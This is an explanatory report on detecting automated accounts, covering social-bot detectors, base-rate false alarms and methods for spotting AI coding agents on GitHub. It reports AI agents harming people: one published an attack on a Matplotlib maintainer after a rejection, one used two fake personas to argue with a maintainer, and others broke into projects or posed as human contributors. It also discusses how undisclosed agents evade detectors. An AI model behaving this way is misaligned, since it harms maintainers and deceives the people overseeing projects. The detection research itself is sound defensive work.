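| PyPI upload | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Probably weeks | PyPI had accepted three versions of the package |

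## What did the hunt for bots on social networks teach about detection?

Social networks had to deal with automated accounts long before code hosts did. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first research on detecting them to January 2010 and classifies 236 detectors published since. The bots were mostly simple programs that posed as people to post spam, inflate follower counts or spread political messages. Researchers and platforms looked for them by scoring each account on its own characteristics (as in Botometer), examining its links to other accounts (as in SybilRank), and searching for groups of accounts that acted in step (as in SynchroTrap).

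### Botometer: scoring one account at a time

Researchers at Indiana University launched Botometer, a public tool for Twitter (now X), in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It had handled more than a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) described it.

For each account, the tool downloads up to 200 recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention the account. From these it calculates 1,150 numerical features that describe the profile, the account's contacts, its network of retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts, its language and its sentiment. Examples are the number of digits in the username and the usual gap between tweets. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then scores the account. Each tree classifies the account through a series of yes/no tests on the features, and the bot score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot.

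An algorithm chooses the trees' questions using labelled examples. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) started with about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. Other researchers had caught the bots years earlier using decoy accounts. Varol's team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

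Botometer reached 0.95 on accounts from the same collection as its training data, but only 0.85 on newer accounts that the researchers and four volunteers had labelled by hand. Adding the newer accounts to the training data raised the figure to 0.94. The labels were uncertain, since two people labelling the same account agreed only 75% of the time. From the scores, Varol and colleagues estimated that 9–15% of active English-language accounts were bots.

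### SybilRank: following friendships

Copying a real profile is easy, but getting many real people to accept a fake account as a friend is harder. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues used this difficulty in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012) to find Sybil accounts, multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as different people. They tried their system, SybilRank, on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, where friendships were mutual and new members needed an invitation.

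1. Staff check a few accounts in each community of users and choose genuine ones as seeds. Each seed receives an equal amount of "trust".
2. Every account that holds trust divides it equally among its friends, and this repeats for several rounds.
3. The process stops early. Trust can reach the fakes only through the few friendships between fake and real accounts, so little has arrived by then. If the rounds continued for long enough, trust would even out across the network and the difference would disappear.
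4. SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popularity alone does not help, and ranks the accounts. Staff inspect them from the bottom up.

In a snapshot of 11 million Tuenti users from August 2011, nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Tuenti had been relying on user reports, and about 5% of the accounts flagged that way were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could check the 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours, while finding the same number of fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

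Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes that had befriended many real users ranked higher. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders cannot work out SybilRank's recall, the share of all fakes that it found.

Later systems tried to close this gap. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reported that its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020), a Facebook study, judged accounts by how people responded to their friend requests. It reported an AUC above 0.9 even for new accounts that had sent only a few requests. SybilRank could not judge such accounts well.

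### SynchroTrap: finding accounts that act in step

An attacker has a limited number of machines and often a paying customer with a deadline, so the attacker's accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time, often from the same network addresses. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system they built to look for this pattern on Facebook and Instagram.

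SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page the account liked or the network address it used. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period of each other, such as an hour. The system calculates the similarity of each pair of accounts by dividing the number of matching actions by the number of distinct actions over a longer period, such as a week. If two accounts upload ten photos each and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap then links similar pairs into clusters. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid penalising real users whose actions happened to coincide.

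In August 2013 the system uncovered 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the accounts and judged over 99% malicious. Facebook's other defences had caught only about 12% of them.

Many of these accounts belonged to real people. In campaigns that installed rogue apps, attackers had used malware or deception to take over about 64% of the accounts that staff reviewed. SynchroTrap could find them because it compares what accounts do, whether or not a real person owns them. An attacker can evade it by spreading actions out over time, but this slows the campaign down.

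Staff could inspect what SynchroTrap flagged, but, as with SybilRank, nobody could count what it missed.

### False alarms

By 2020, social scientists were using Botometer widely to count the bots in political debates. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested it on 4,134 accounts, collecting scores every day for three months. Many of these accounts should have been easy to classify, since the humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots were self-declared.

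The AUC was 0.85, but many studies count an account as a bot if its score passes a fixed cut-off, and AUC does not show how many of those classifications are correct. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, in line with the upper estimate from Varol and colleagues, and applied a cut-off of 0.76 from an earlier study. Of the accounts above the cut-off, 41% were human, and about 80% of the bots fell below it. When the humans were all German politicians, 76% of the accounts above the cut-off were human.

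The 41% figure implies that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, but these errors added up because there were nearly six humans for every bot. The scores also drifted enough that 27% of the self-declared bots scored both above and below the cut-off during the three months.

The same arithmetic applies to any detector. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are of the kind being sought. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and wrongly flags 2% of other accounts. Among 1,000,000 accounts with a base rate of 1%, it finds 9,500 of the 10,000 accounts sought, but also flags 19,800 of the other 990,000. Only about 32% of its 29,300 flags are correct. The table shows the same detector at other base rates.

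| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | about 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | about 32% |
| 15% | 142,500 | 17,000 | about 89% |
| 40% | 380,000 | 12,000 | about 97% |

If 1% of accounts were bots, the detector would have to wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of the other accounts to reach 90% precision, which is one-twentieth of its actual rate.

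Botometer's developers had anticipated part of this problem. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, explain that users often took a score of, say, 60% to mean a 60% chance that the account was a bot. An earlier version of the tool had therefore added a second score that uses Bayes' theorem to take the base rate into account:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

Suppose a certain score is five times as common among bots as among humans. With the 15% base rate that Botometer assumes, an account with this score has about a 47% chance of being a bot. With a base rate of 1%, the chance is about 5%. The correction therefore depends on a good estimate of the base rate, and on new accounts resembling the training data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also tested the corrected score, using a cut-off of 0.25 from another study. About 45% of the flagged accounts were human, and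 the test missed 71% of the bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found signs of partial automation in only one account. The developers also released a new version, trained partly on the accounts from the critique, with a separate classifier for each type of bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that it performed better overall but thought several of their objections still held, including the shortage of training data in other languages.

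Yang and colleagues also advise against fixed cut-offs and recommend comparing the spread of scores between groups of accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser object that groups with the same share of bots can have quite different spreads. Even if Yang and colleagues are right, their advice mainly helps researchers, because a platform that has to decide whether to suspend an account needs a cut-off somewhere.

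In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no social bots. They also noted that some of Botometer's training examples were labelled as bots only because they had joined "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. However, their check relied on human judgement, and people are poor at recognising sophisticated bots. In an experiment that Cresci describes, hundreds of experienced social media users identified older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24% of the time. Both the critics and the developers lacked a reliable way to establish which accounts were bots.

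### Why high scores on test data meant little

Researchers reported near-perfect accuracy for many later detectors on public collections of labelled accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues investigated why by training small decision trees, with at most four levels of yes/no questions, on the most widely used collections.

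On one of the most popular collections of labelled accounts, a single question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all used the word. The collection's creators later confirmed this origin but corrected a guess by Hays and colleagues about which project it was. On another collection, asking whether the account had a verified badge gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best published detector. The creators of that collection had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

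Such shortcuts fail on other collections. Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on all the collections but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for ten collections. For seven of them, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bots and on humans) was between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The three better results involved collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

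Yang and colleagues do not dispute the general problem, and their own experiments also show that classifiers are less accurate on accounts from a collection they were not trained on. They say the best solution is to label new accounts from the setting of interest and train on those, though they admit that this is often impractical.

Bots also changed in response to detection. Cresci describes three waves. The earliest bots had bare profiles and few contacts. After about 2011, bots had fuller profiles and followed one another. From 2016, they had many real contacts and mixed a few malicious posts with many harmless ones. A classifier built for second-wave bots worked on that wave but failed on the third. Platforms removed about 60% of the older bots but only 5% of the newer ones.

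This shift led researchers to move from single accounts towards groups. Cresci notes that group methods also have weaknesses, since a small, loosely coordinated set of bots may leave too little evidence and highly coordinated humans may look automated. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), by Botometer's creators, predicted an arms race, like the earlier one over spam, that would end only when early detection made deception expensive enough.

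### After language models

Language models removed one of the remaining signs of a bot, its clumsy and repetitive text. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, documented an early case. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a common opening of ChatGPT's refusals, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Many of the rest linked to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers then collected all 1,140 accounts in the search results that linked to these sites, and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites.

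The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and replied to one another. Most were more than seven years old. Botometer gave nearly all of them scores on the human side of its scale, so its recall was close to zero. The accounts were easier to recognise as a group, because they followed one another densely and were about twelve times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group.

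Yang and Menczer also tried an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text. With the best cut-off, it performed fairly well on an equal mix of fox8 bots and humans. They applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some of the others had scored highly for tweets as short as "thank you" or "amen". They had tuned the cut-off on data that was half bots, but bots of this kind were rare among the random accounts.

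The researchers found the fox8 botnet only because its operator had not filtered out ChatGPT's refusals. They expected later operators to be more careful, so the accounts they caught may not be typical.

Work since then has looked for signals that a language model cannot rewrite. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared two classifiers on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A text classifier, which used 12 features of a profile description and a sample tweet, reached an AUC of 0.83. An account classifier, which used 24 features such as the account's age, follower count and username structure, reached 0.977. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to look more human, for example by removing excess links and hashtags, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, which changed the text features directly, it fell to 0.466, slightly worse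 than chance. The account classifier was essentially unaffected.

This supports relying less on text, but the 0.977 is probably too optimistic. Altering the tweets could not affect the account classifier, since it does not use them. Also, 46% of the humans had verified badges and only 1% of the bots did, which is the kind of shortcut that Hays and colleagues warned about. More than half of the 24 features describe names or profile fields, most of which an operator can choose freely when signing up. Account age is harder to fake, but Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts. On age alone, most of the fox8 accounts would have looked human. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that concealment and weak study methods are still recognised problems in the field.

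### What carries over to code hosts

A bot that posed as a person on a social network was usually a problem in itself. But automation is normal and often welcome on a code host, so finding agents there is a different task from finding misuse.

Suppose the base rate in the example above is 40%, which is close to the share of GitHub's pull requests that begin with a detected agent's draft. The detector then flags 392,000 accounts, and agents run about 97% of them. Suppose also that 1% of all accounts are harmful and that agents run every harmful account. The detector would flag 9,500 harmful accounts, about 2.4% of its total. The platform would still need a way to separate those from hundreds of thousands of ordinary agents, and harmful agents could well be much rarer than this.

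SynchroTrap's approach should still work against large campaigns on a code host, such as hundreds of accounts adding stars to the same project. But it depends on legitimate users behaving in varied ways. When a popular component gets a security fix, Dependabot and other tools may propose nearly identical updates to thousands of projects within hours, and many legitimate agents run from the same cloud providers' addresses. Synchronized activity is therefore weaker evidence of abuse than it was on Facebook. The approach would also miss small operations. The agent that argued with Demir in the AISI test used only two fake personas, far below Facebook's minimum of 200 accounts.

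SybilRank is harder to apply to GitHub, which has no mutual friendships and lets anyone follow anyone. The closest equivalent may be a merged pull request, since a maintainer has to accept it. But an agent could earn merges with small, useful fixes, much as fakes on Tuenti befriended real users. SybilRank is also too slow for some agents. Its designers postponed judging very new accounts because even genuine ones have few links, but hackerbot-claw began scanning for targets the day after its account appeared. Maintainers' responses to an account's first few pull requests would provide evidence sooner, but maintainers also reject pull requests from honest newcomers.

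An account's history is also weaker evidence on a code host, so it often makes more sense to judge actions than accounts. Cresci uses the term "cyborgs" for accounts that combine human and automated activity. These were awkward exceptions for researchers who had to label every account as human or bot, but they are ordinary on GitHub. If a developer with a ten-year-old account gives an agent a token, the account's age is evidence about the developer, not about what the agent will do next. A sudden change in behaviour might mean that the account was stolen, or only that its owner has started using an agent.

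The lessons about testing apply almost unchanged to code hosts. A code host should test a detector on a fresh random sample of its own activity, report precision and recall at a realistic base rate, and repeat the test as agents change.

Ranking cases for review, as Tuenti did, will usually be better than suspending accounts automatically, but review takes a lot of staff time at GitHub's scale. GitHub's figures imply up to 275 million pull requests in September 2026. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of them would produce about 5.5 million false alarms that month. Tuenti's staff could check roughly 300 reported profiles an hour. Checking the false alarms alone would take more than 18,000 hours at that speed, and reading code takes longer than looking at a profile.

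Most responses would therefore have to be automatic, and mild enough that a mistake does little damage. Facebook sent suspicious accounts CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Some attackers or account owners solved them, and SynchroTrap caught 5–15% of the accounts twice. On a code host, a CAPTCHA would also interrupt legitimate machine accounts, whose failure to prove they are human is not a sign of abuse.

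Platforms have always had better evidence than outside researchers, including the network addresses that SynchroTrap relied on. The gap on Twitter widened in 2023, when the company ended free access to its data, which halted many research projects. On GitHub, anyone can still read the commits and pull requests of public projects, and researchers have used them to build detectors for agents.

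## How can an agent be recognised from its traces on a code host?

Many coding agents identify themselves. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogued the marks that about three dozen of them were leaving on GitHub in October 2025. The marks appear in five places:

- Accounts. Some agents, including Copilot and Devin, work under an account of their own.
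- Commits. An agent may appear as the author or, more often, as a co-author in a trailer.
- Files. Projects keep instructions for agents in files with standard names, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for several other tools. Configuration files hold settings, such as which actions an agent may take without asking.
- Branches. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and some agents put their own name at the start of the branch's name. OpenAI's Codex uses "codex/".
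- Labels. Some agents attach a tag with their name to their pull requests.

On 20 October 2025, a GitHub search for an email address that Claude Code uses in its commits returned about 2.7 million results, and a search for branch names beginning with "codex/" returned about 2.1 million. These totals are rough and include some false matches.

A trailer is direct evidence that an agent worked on a commit, while an instruction file shows only that somebody prepared the project for one. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in *Agents on the Patch Path*, when they looked for agents' work in commits referenced by GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws. Their rules linked 498 advisories to an agent, but 29 of these matches confused a person's name with an AI tool's. Of the other 469, 448 had a mark that credited an agent directly, and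 21 had only an instruction or configuration file.

Traces are often missing, even in projects that use agents. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with some trace of an agent had none in their commits. They also estimated that 20% of projects with agent files keep all those files out of the shared repository.

### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for these traces on a much larger scale. They compared the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts. They sorted agents into four types by the main trace each one leaves.

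| Type | Main trace | Example | Correct matches in the April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Commits from one central bot account | OpenHands | 92 of 92 |
| B | Text in the commit message | Replit | 86 of 95 |
| C | A suffix on each developer's author name | Aider | 33 of 38 |
| D | A configuration file and almost nothing else | Cursor | 46 of 50 |

The last column comes from the researchers' manual checks of random samples. They report 495 checks, although the sample sizes they list add up to 485. Bot accounts were the most reliable sign, with no errors in either of the two snapshots checked. Text in commit messages was less reliable. A quarter of those matches were wrong in the October 2025 sample, and part of the later improvement came from a better search pattern for Replit. For type C, one search matched people named Claude.

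The checks measure precision, but nobody knows the recall because there is no complete list of agents' commits. Khosravani and Mockus instead measured how many commits one kind of search missed that another found. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits. When they also searched the text of commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. In the April 2026 snapshot, the combined search found 25 times as many commits as the account search alone.

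The gap is this wide because Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name and adds a credit to itself in the commit message. Most of the other agents have one dominant trace, so multiplying their counts by 30 would be a mistake.

Type D agents are the hardest to count. In December 2024, Copilot's instruction files appeared in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left a mark in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Cursor's files appeared in 28,909 projects, but the search found no Cursor commits. A file does not prove that anybody used the agent. Of the 21,078 projects with Claude files in the April 2026 snapshot, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude mark. In the rest, developers may have used Claude without leaving a mark, or may never have used it.

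Results also depend on whether researchers look at commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Codex had 814,522 of those pull requests but only 843 marked commits in the census, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 marked commits. One reason is that many projects "squash" a pull request's commits into one, which can drop the agent's name. Over the same months, a count based on pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects where commits revealed Claude Code.

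The choice between pull requests and commits as a source also affects what agents appear to do. For Devin, which is common in both, new features made up 45% of classified pull requests but only 21% of classified commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

GitHub estimates that agents drafted more than 40% of September's pull requests. The estimate excludes changes that a developer or agent pushed to a project without a pull request, and much of Claude Code's work seems to arrive that way.

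### How many projects use an agent

An updated version of *Agentic Much?*, with data up to 21 February 2026, raises its estimate of agent adoption to 22.20–28.66% of 128,018 projects. Robbes and colleagues looked for the same kinds of marks as before and covered more than 50 agents. Files showed adoption in 12.08% of projects, and commits showed it in a further 11.51%.

The census found a much smaller share of projects with marked commits than *Agentic Much?* did. Between December 2025 and April 2026, it found them in 315,426 projects, which is under 0.2% of 180 million repositories. Many public repositories are copies or abandoned experiments in which nobody is using any tool, so *Agentic Much?* is the better guide to projects that people are working on. Both results are out of date because agents' activity has grown so much since the spring.

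One trace of an agent is also enough for a project to count as an adopter, so adopters range from projects with a handful of marked commits to projects where agents helped write most of the code.

### Detecting agents after removing their labels

If a developer leaves no identifying mark, a detector has to rely on the work itself. Researchers test this approach by hiding the known labels on work and checking whether a classifier can recover them.

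*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) used a classifier to tell five known agents apart, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.2%. The most useful clue for Codex was whether commit messages ran over several lines, but the study measured only how much this clue mattered, not whether multi-line messages pointed towards or away from Codex. A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed trailers and tool names before measuring anything and found that Codex stands out for its short messages. Trailers also add lines to a message, so a classifier that counts lines may be detecting the trailers, which are labels it is supposed to work without.

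*AgenTag* also compared agents' pull requests with 6,618 that the AIDev dataset attributes to humans. On an equal mix of the two, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89. It scored 0.85 using just the title and description, but 0.65 using just the code. Human programmers often have a recognisable coding style, whereas agents seem to write rather conventional code and differ mainly in how they describe it.

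Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 334, or 5%, of the pull requests labelled "human". Of the 40 pull requests in this group that the classifier ranked as most agent-like, 14 openly disclosed AI use, 16 had a structure typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of agent and human commits makes detection look easier than it is. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used the proportions found in 1,226 established GitHub projects, where 5.9% of the commits in the main test carried an agent's mark. They hid the marks and tested on projects left out of the training data. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859. At its chosen cut-off, it found half of the agents' commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents.

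It flagged roughly 240,000 of 2.7 million commits, and about 80,000 of those had carried an agent's mark. Some of the other 160,000 may also be agents' work, since the researchers had to count every commit without a recognised mark as human. The true precision could therefore be higher than 33%, by an unknown amount.

Most of the detector's signal came from the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same project and month, the detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. An update from Anthropic could change the length of Claude Code's messages, and people's messages have also been getting longer.

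Two further tests suggest that such detectors don't stay accurate. In the first, the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data and then tested on it. The AUC of the detector that had done best fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing. Another detector ranked the commits somewhat better but, at the cut-off chosen for known agents, found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. In the second test, they trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The drop came when fewer of Copilot's commits carried its standard template.

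Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detector scores can help a maintainer decide what to review first but cannot establish who wrote a commit. Even among the 1% of commits that one detector ranked most suspicious, fewer than a third were marked as written by agents.

### Judging accounts by their behaviour

Other detectors examine an account's activity over time instead of individual commits. Early ones, built for simple bots, mainly checked for repetition.

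BoDeGHa groups an account's comments on issues and pull requests by similarity, because a bot tends to reuse a few templates. Its developers trained and tested it on 5,000 accounts, including 527 bots, and reported an F1 score of 0.98. BIMAN, from 2020, uses authors' names, their commit messages, and the files and projects they change. It reached an AUC of 0.9. BotHunter, from 2022, uses 19 features of an account's profile, activity and comments. It had an F1 score of about 0.92. Golzadeh (2023), one of BoDeGHa's developers, compared existing methods and combined them into a single model.

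A newer model, BIMBAS, uses the sequence of an account's activities instead of its text. Chidambaram, Decan and their colleague Tom Mens developed it and released it in a tool called RABBIT. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, RABBIT first checks the account's type on GitHub, which can be an organisation, a bot that acts for a registered app, or a user. It classifies an account as a bot if GitHub lists it as one, and analyses behaviour only for accounts of the type "user".

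An undisclosed agent would be in that last group, but these tools were trained on a different kind of bot. Khosravani and Mockus point out that older bots keep predictable schedules, change a narrow range of files and write from templates, while agents produce varied work under identities that look human. BoDeGHa gives high scores to accounts that repeat themselves, so an agent that writes a fresh reply to each maintainer might well score low.

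AgentScan, which the developer Matteo Gabriele built in 2026, targets agents directly. It scores an account's recent public GitHub activity for patterns that look automated, and doesn't use AI to do so. Maintainers can run it automatically on each new pull request and have it add a comment or a label. Woodpecker CI's *AgentScan* plugin does much the same for projects that use that CI service.

In *AgentScan*, Gabriele calls the tool's results "indicators, not verdicts" and warns that sophisticated automated accounts can go undetected and that real developers are sometimes flagged. The documentation gives no error rates. Because the results can be wrong, AgentScan also keeps a list of accounts that a person has verified, with a procedure for disputing entries. These safeguards are important because a public label on a pull request can embarrass a newcomer who is wrongly flagged after a busy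 weekend.

The account Kai Gritun should be recognisable as an agent's from its activity across repositories. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, an agent opened the account on 1 February 2026 and sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories within two weeks. Several major projects merged its work. A maintainer who saw only one of those pull requests had little reason to suspect an agent, but few new human contributors send seven a day to projects they have never worked on.

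### What 59 hours of activity showed about MJ Rathbun

The best-documented use of timing concerns MJ Rathbun, the account that published an attack on the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February. Shambaugh asked the public to help analyse the account's behaviour. Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet showing how, and Shambaugh used his instructions to collect a fuller record of the account's GitHub activity.

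Shambaugh (2026), in *Forensics and More Fallout*, reported that the account was active for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, acting at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack about eight hours in and continued for another 51.

The timing of the account's activity is good evidence that software was running it. One person could hardly have kept up that rhythm for two and a half days. People working in shifts could have, but they would have had little obvious reason to do so for small changes to other people's projects. The timing does not show what kind of software it was, because an old-fashioned script can also run all night. But the account also answered a particular reviewer's decision with an argument about that reviewer, which a simple script could not have done.

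Shambaugh took the pattern as a sign that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, which is reasonable if "autonomously" means that nobody was typing each message. But the pattern doesn't show who decided to attack him. An operator could have told the agent at the start to retaliate against anyone who obstructed it, or could have sent one instruction during the eighth hour. The agent could also have come up with the idea itself. All three explanations fit the 59-hour pattern. Shambaugh accepts that the question is open, but he thinks the answer matters less than many people assume, because it would be bad whether the operator or the agent made the decision.

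He also plotted the account's activity by time of day, which can hint at where a person lives. This didn't help because much of the agent's activity was in reply to other people, so its busy hours reflected when users in the United States were awake.

The agent's own statements were no better as evidence. It later commented that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice.

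### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a pull request "is AI" may want to know whether AI wrote the code, whether an agent submitted it, whether a person supervised the work, or whether the change is harmful. The answers are independent. For example, a developer may read every line of a bug fix that an agent wrote and then submit it by hand, and an agent may submit code that a person wrote.

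It is sometimes impossible to tell whether a person or an agent wrote a piece of code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no agent's mark, and nothing else in the public record shows who was right. A commit trailer naming an agent would have helped, but it would not show how much of the code the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus recommend treating commits with such trailers as "agent-touched".

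Supervision leaves fewer traces than authorship. The study behind the Help Net Security report on small teams sorted 25,264 pull requests by agents according to who reviewed them and who committed to them. This shows whether a person was involved, but not whether that person read the code carefully. Robbes and colleagues note that comments within a pull request can reveal more, as when a maintainer asks the agent to redo something. The most complete evidence is the agent's session log, which records the instructions, the replies and each command. Codex adds a link to this log to its pull requests, but outsiders can't open it because OpenAI keeps the logs on its servers behind a login.

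Whether a change is harmful depends on what it does. Datadog, a monitoring company that hackerbot-claw attacked in February, checks pull requests with a system called BewAIre, which uses language models in two stages to classify each change as benign or malicious and give reasons. The classification is based on the change itself, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote it. An AI label would be a poor substitute because it can apply to both helpful and harmful work. In the study by Segal and colleagues, the 448 advisories with direct evidence of an agent concerned the repair of security flaws, but hackerbot-claw also announced that it was an agent while it was breaking into projects.

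| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI write the code? | Trailers; the style and length of messages | How much a person wrote or changed |
| Did an agent submit it? | A bot account; activity day and night; many pull requests to unfamiliar projects | Whether the software was an agent or a simple script |
| Did a person supervise? | Reviews, edits and comments; session logs | Whether the reviewer read the code carefully |
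| Is it harmful? | The code, and what happens when it runs | What its author intended |

The last question is usually the most urgent for the maintainer of a small project, but most of the research described here addresses the first, largely because trailers give researchers labelled examples to learn from.

### When the operator does not want to be found

Open marks depend on the operator's cooperation. They are useful for counting agents whose operators have nothing to hide, and they help honest developers follow a project's rules. An operator who intends harm gains nothing from leaving them, so their absence is weak evidence of who is behind an account.

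Many studies nevertheless treat unmarked accounts as human. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) uses a typical method. It first identifies known agent accounts, then finds bots using GitHub's tag, the word "bot" in a username and a list of 385 known bots. It classifies the remaining accounts as human. This rule is workable for research on ordinary development, but it would have classified the two fake personas in the AISI test as human.

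Detectors that work without marks only partly solve the problem, because they are trained on agents whose work was originally marked. Horikawa and colleagues caution that finding commits whose labels a researcher has hidden is different from finding agents whose operators never disclosed them. Undisclosed agents may use different tools, do different tasks, and take more care over how their work looks. The weak results on unfamiliar agents suggest that a detector could miss nearly all undisclosed ones.

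An agent's behaviour is somewhat harder to disguise than its text, because an agent that works slowly enough to pass for a person loses much of its advantage. Behavioural evidence therefore helps against operators who want volume, but much less against a single convincing pull request like the one sent to myNetwork.

Marks can also be false, as hackerbot-claw's profile may have been. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that toolmakers record attribution at commit time, in a signed form that survives later editing. A signature would make a mark more trustworthy, but the lack of one would not show that a commit came from a person.

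### What GitHub can see and what it has disclosed

GitHub has better evidence than any of these researchers. It can see the token and network address behind each request, when each account was created, and which accounts it has closed. It can also compare activity in public and private repositories.

Sign-up data may be the most useful for finding personas. After an incident of this kind, WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, argued that the useful evidence is what a service knows about the account that endorsed a malicious pull request. Its product records more than 20 characteristics of the device behind each sign-in, along with timing and network signals. WorkOS has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the AISI case. To Demir, the two accounts looked like strangers who agreed with each other. If both had signed up from the same machine or network, GitHub could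 have discovered that without reading any code.

Records of requests are also valuable, because much of what an account does on GitHub, such as reading files or listing a company's projects, leaves no public trace. Datadog Security Labs found groups of accounts that explored the GitHub pages of many companies over several weeks. Most of the individual requests were unremarkable, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers looked at many accounts together, as SynchroTrap did on Facebook. Companies can see some of this activity on their own projects in GitHub's audit logs, but only GitHub can see the requests to every customer. A Datadog rule called *GitHub activity from automated scraping tool* searches a company's audit logs for the names that common scraping programs send with their requests. As with trailers, this catches programs that identify themselves.

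Even GitHub's records have gaps. An agent that runs on a developer's own computer sends its requests from the developer's usual IP address. GitHub also doesn't have the session logs of other companies' agents, so it has little direct evidence of how people supervise them.

GitHub has said very little about how it uses this information. It does not appear to have published the signals behind the count of agents' pull requests in *Octoverse*, or their error rates. It also does not show other users its assessment of an ordinary account. AgentScan tries to fill this gap, according to AI Productivity's *AgentScan Tries to Spot AI Bot Accounts Flooding GitHub Projects*.

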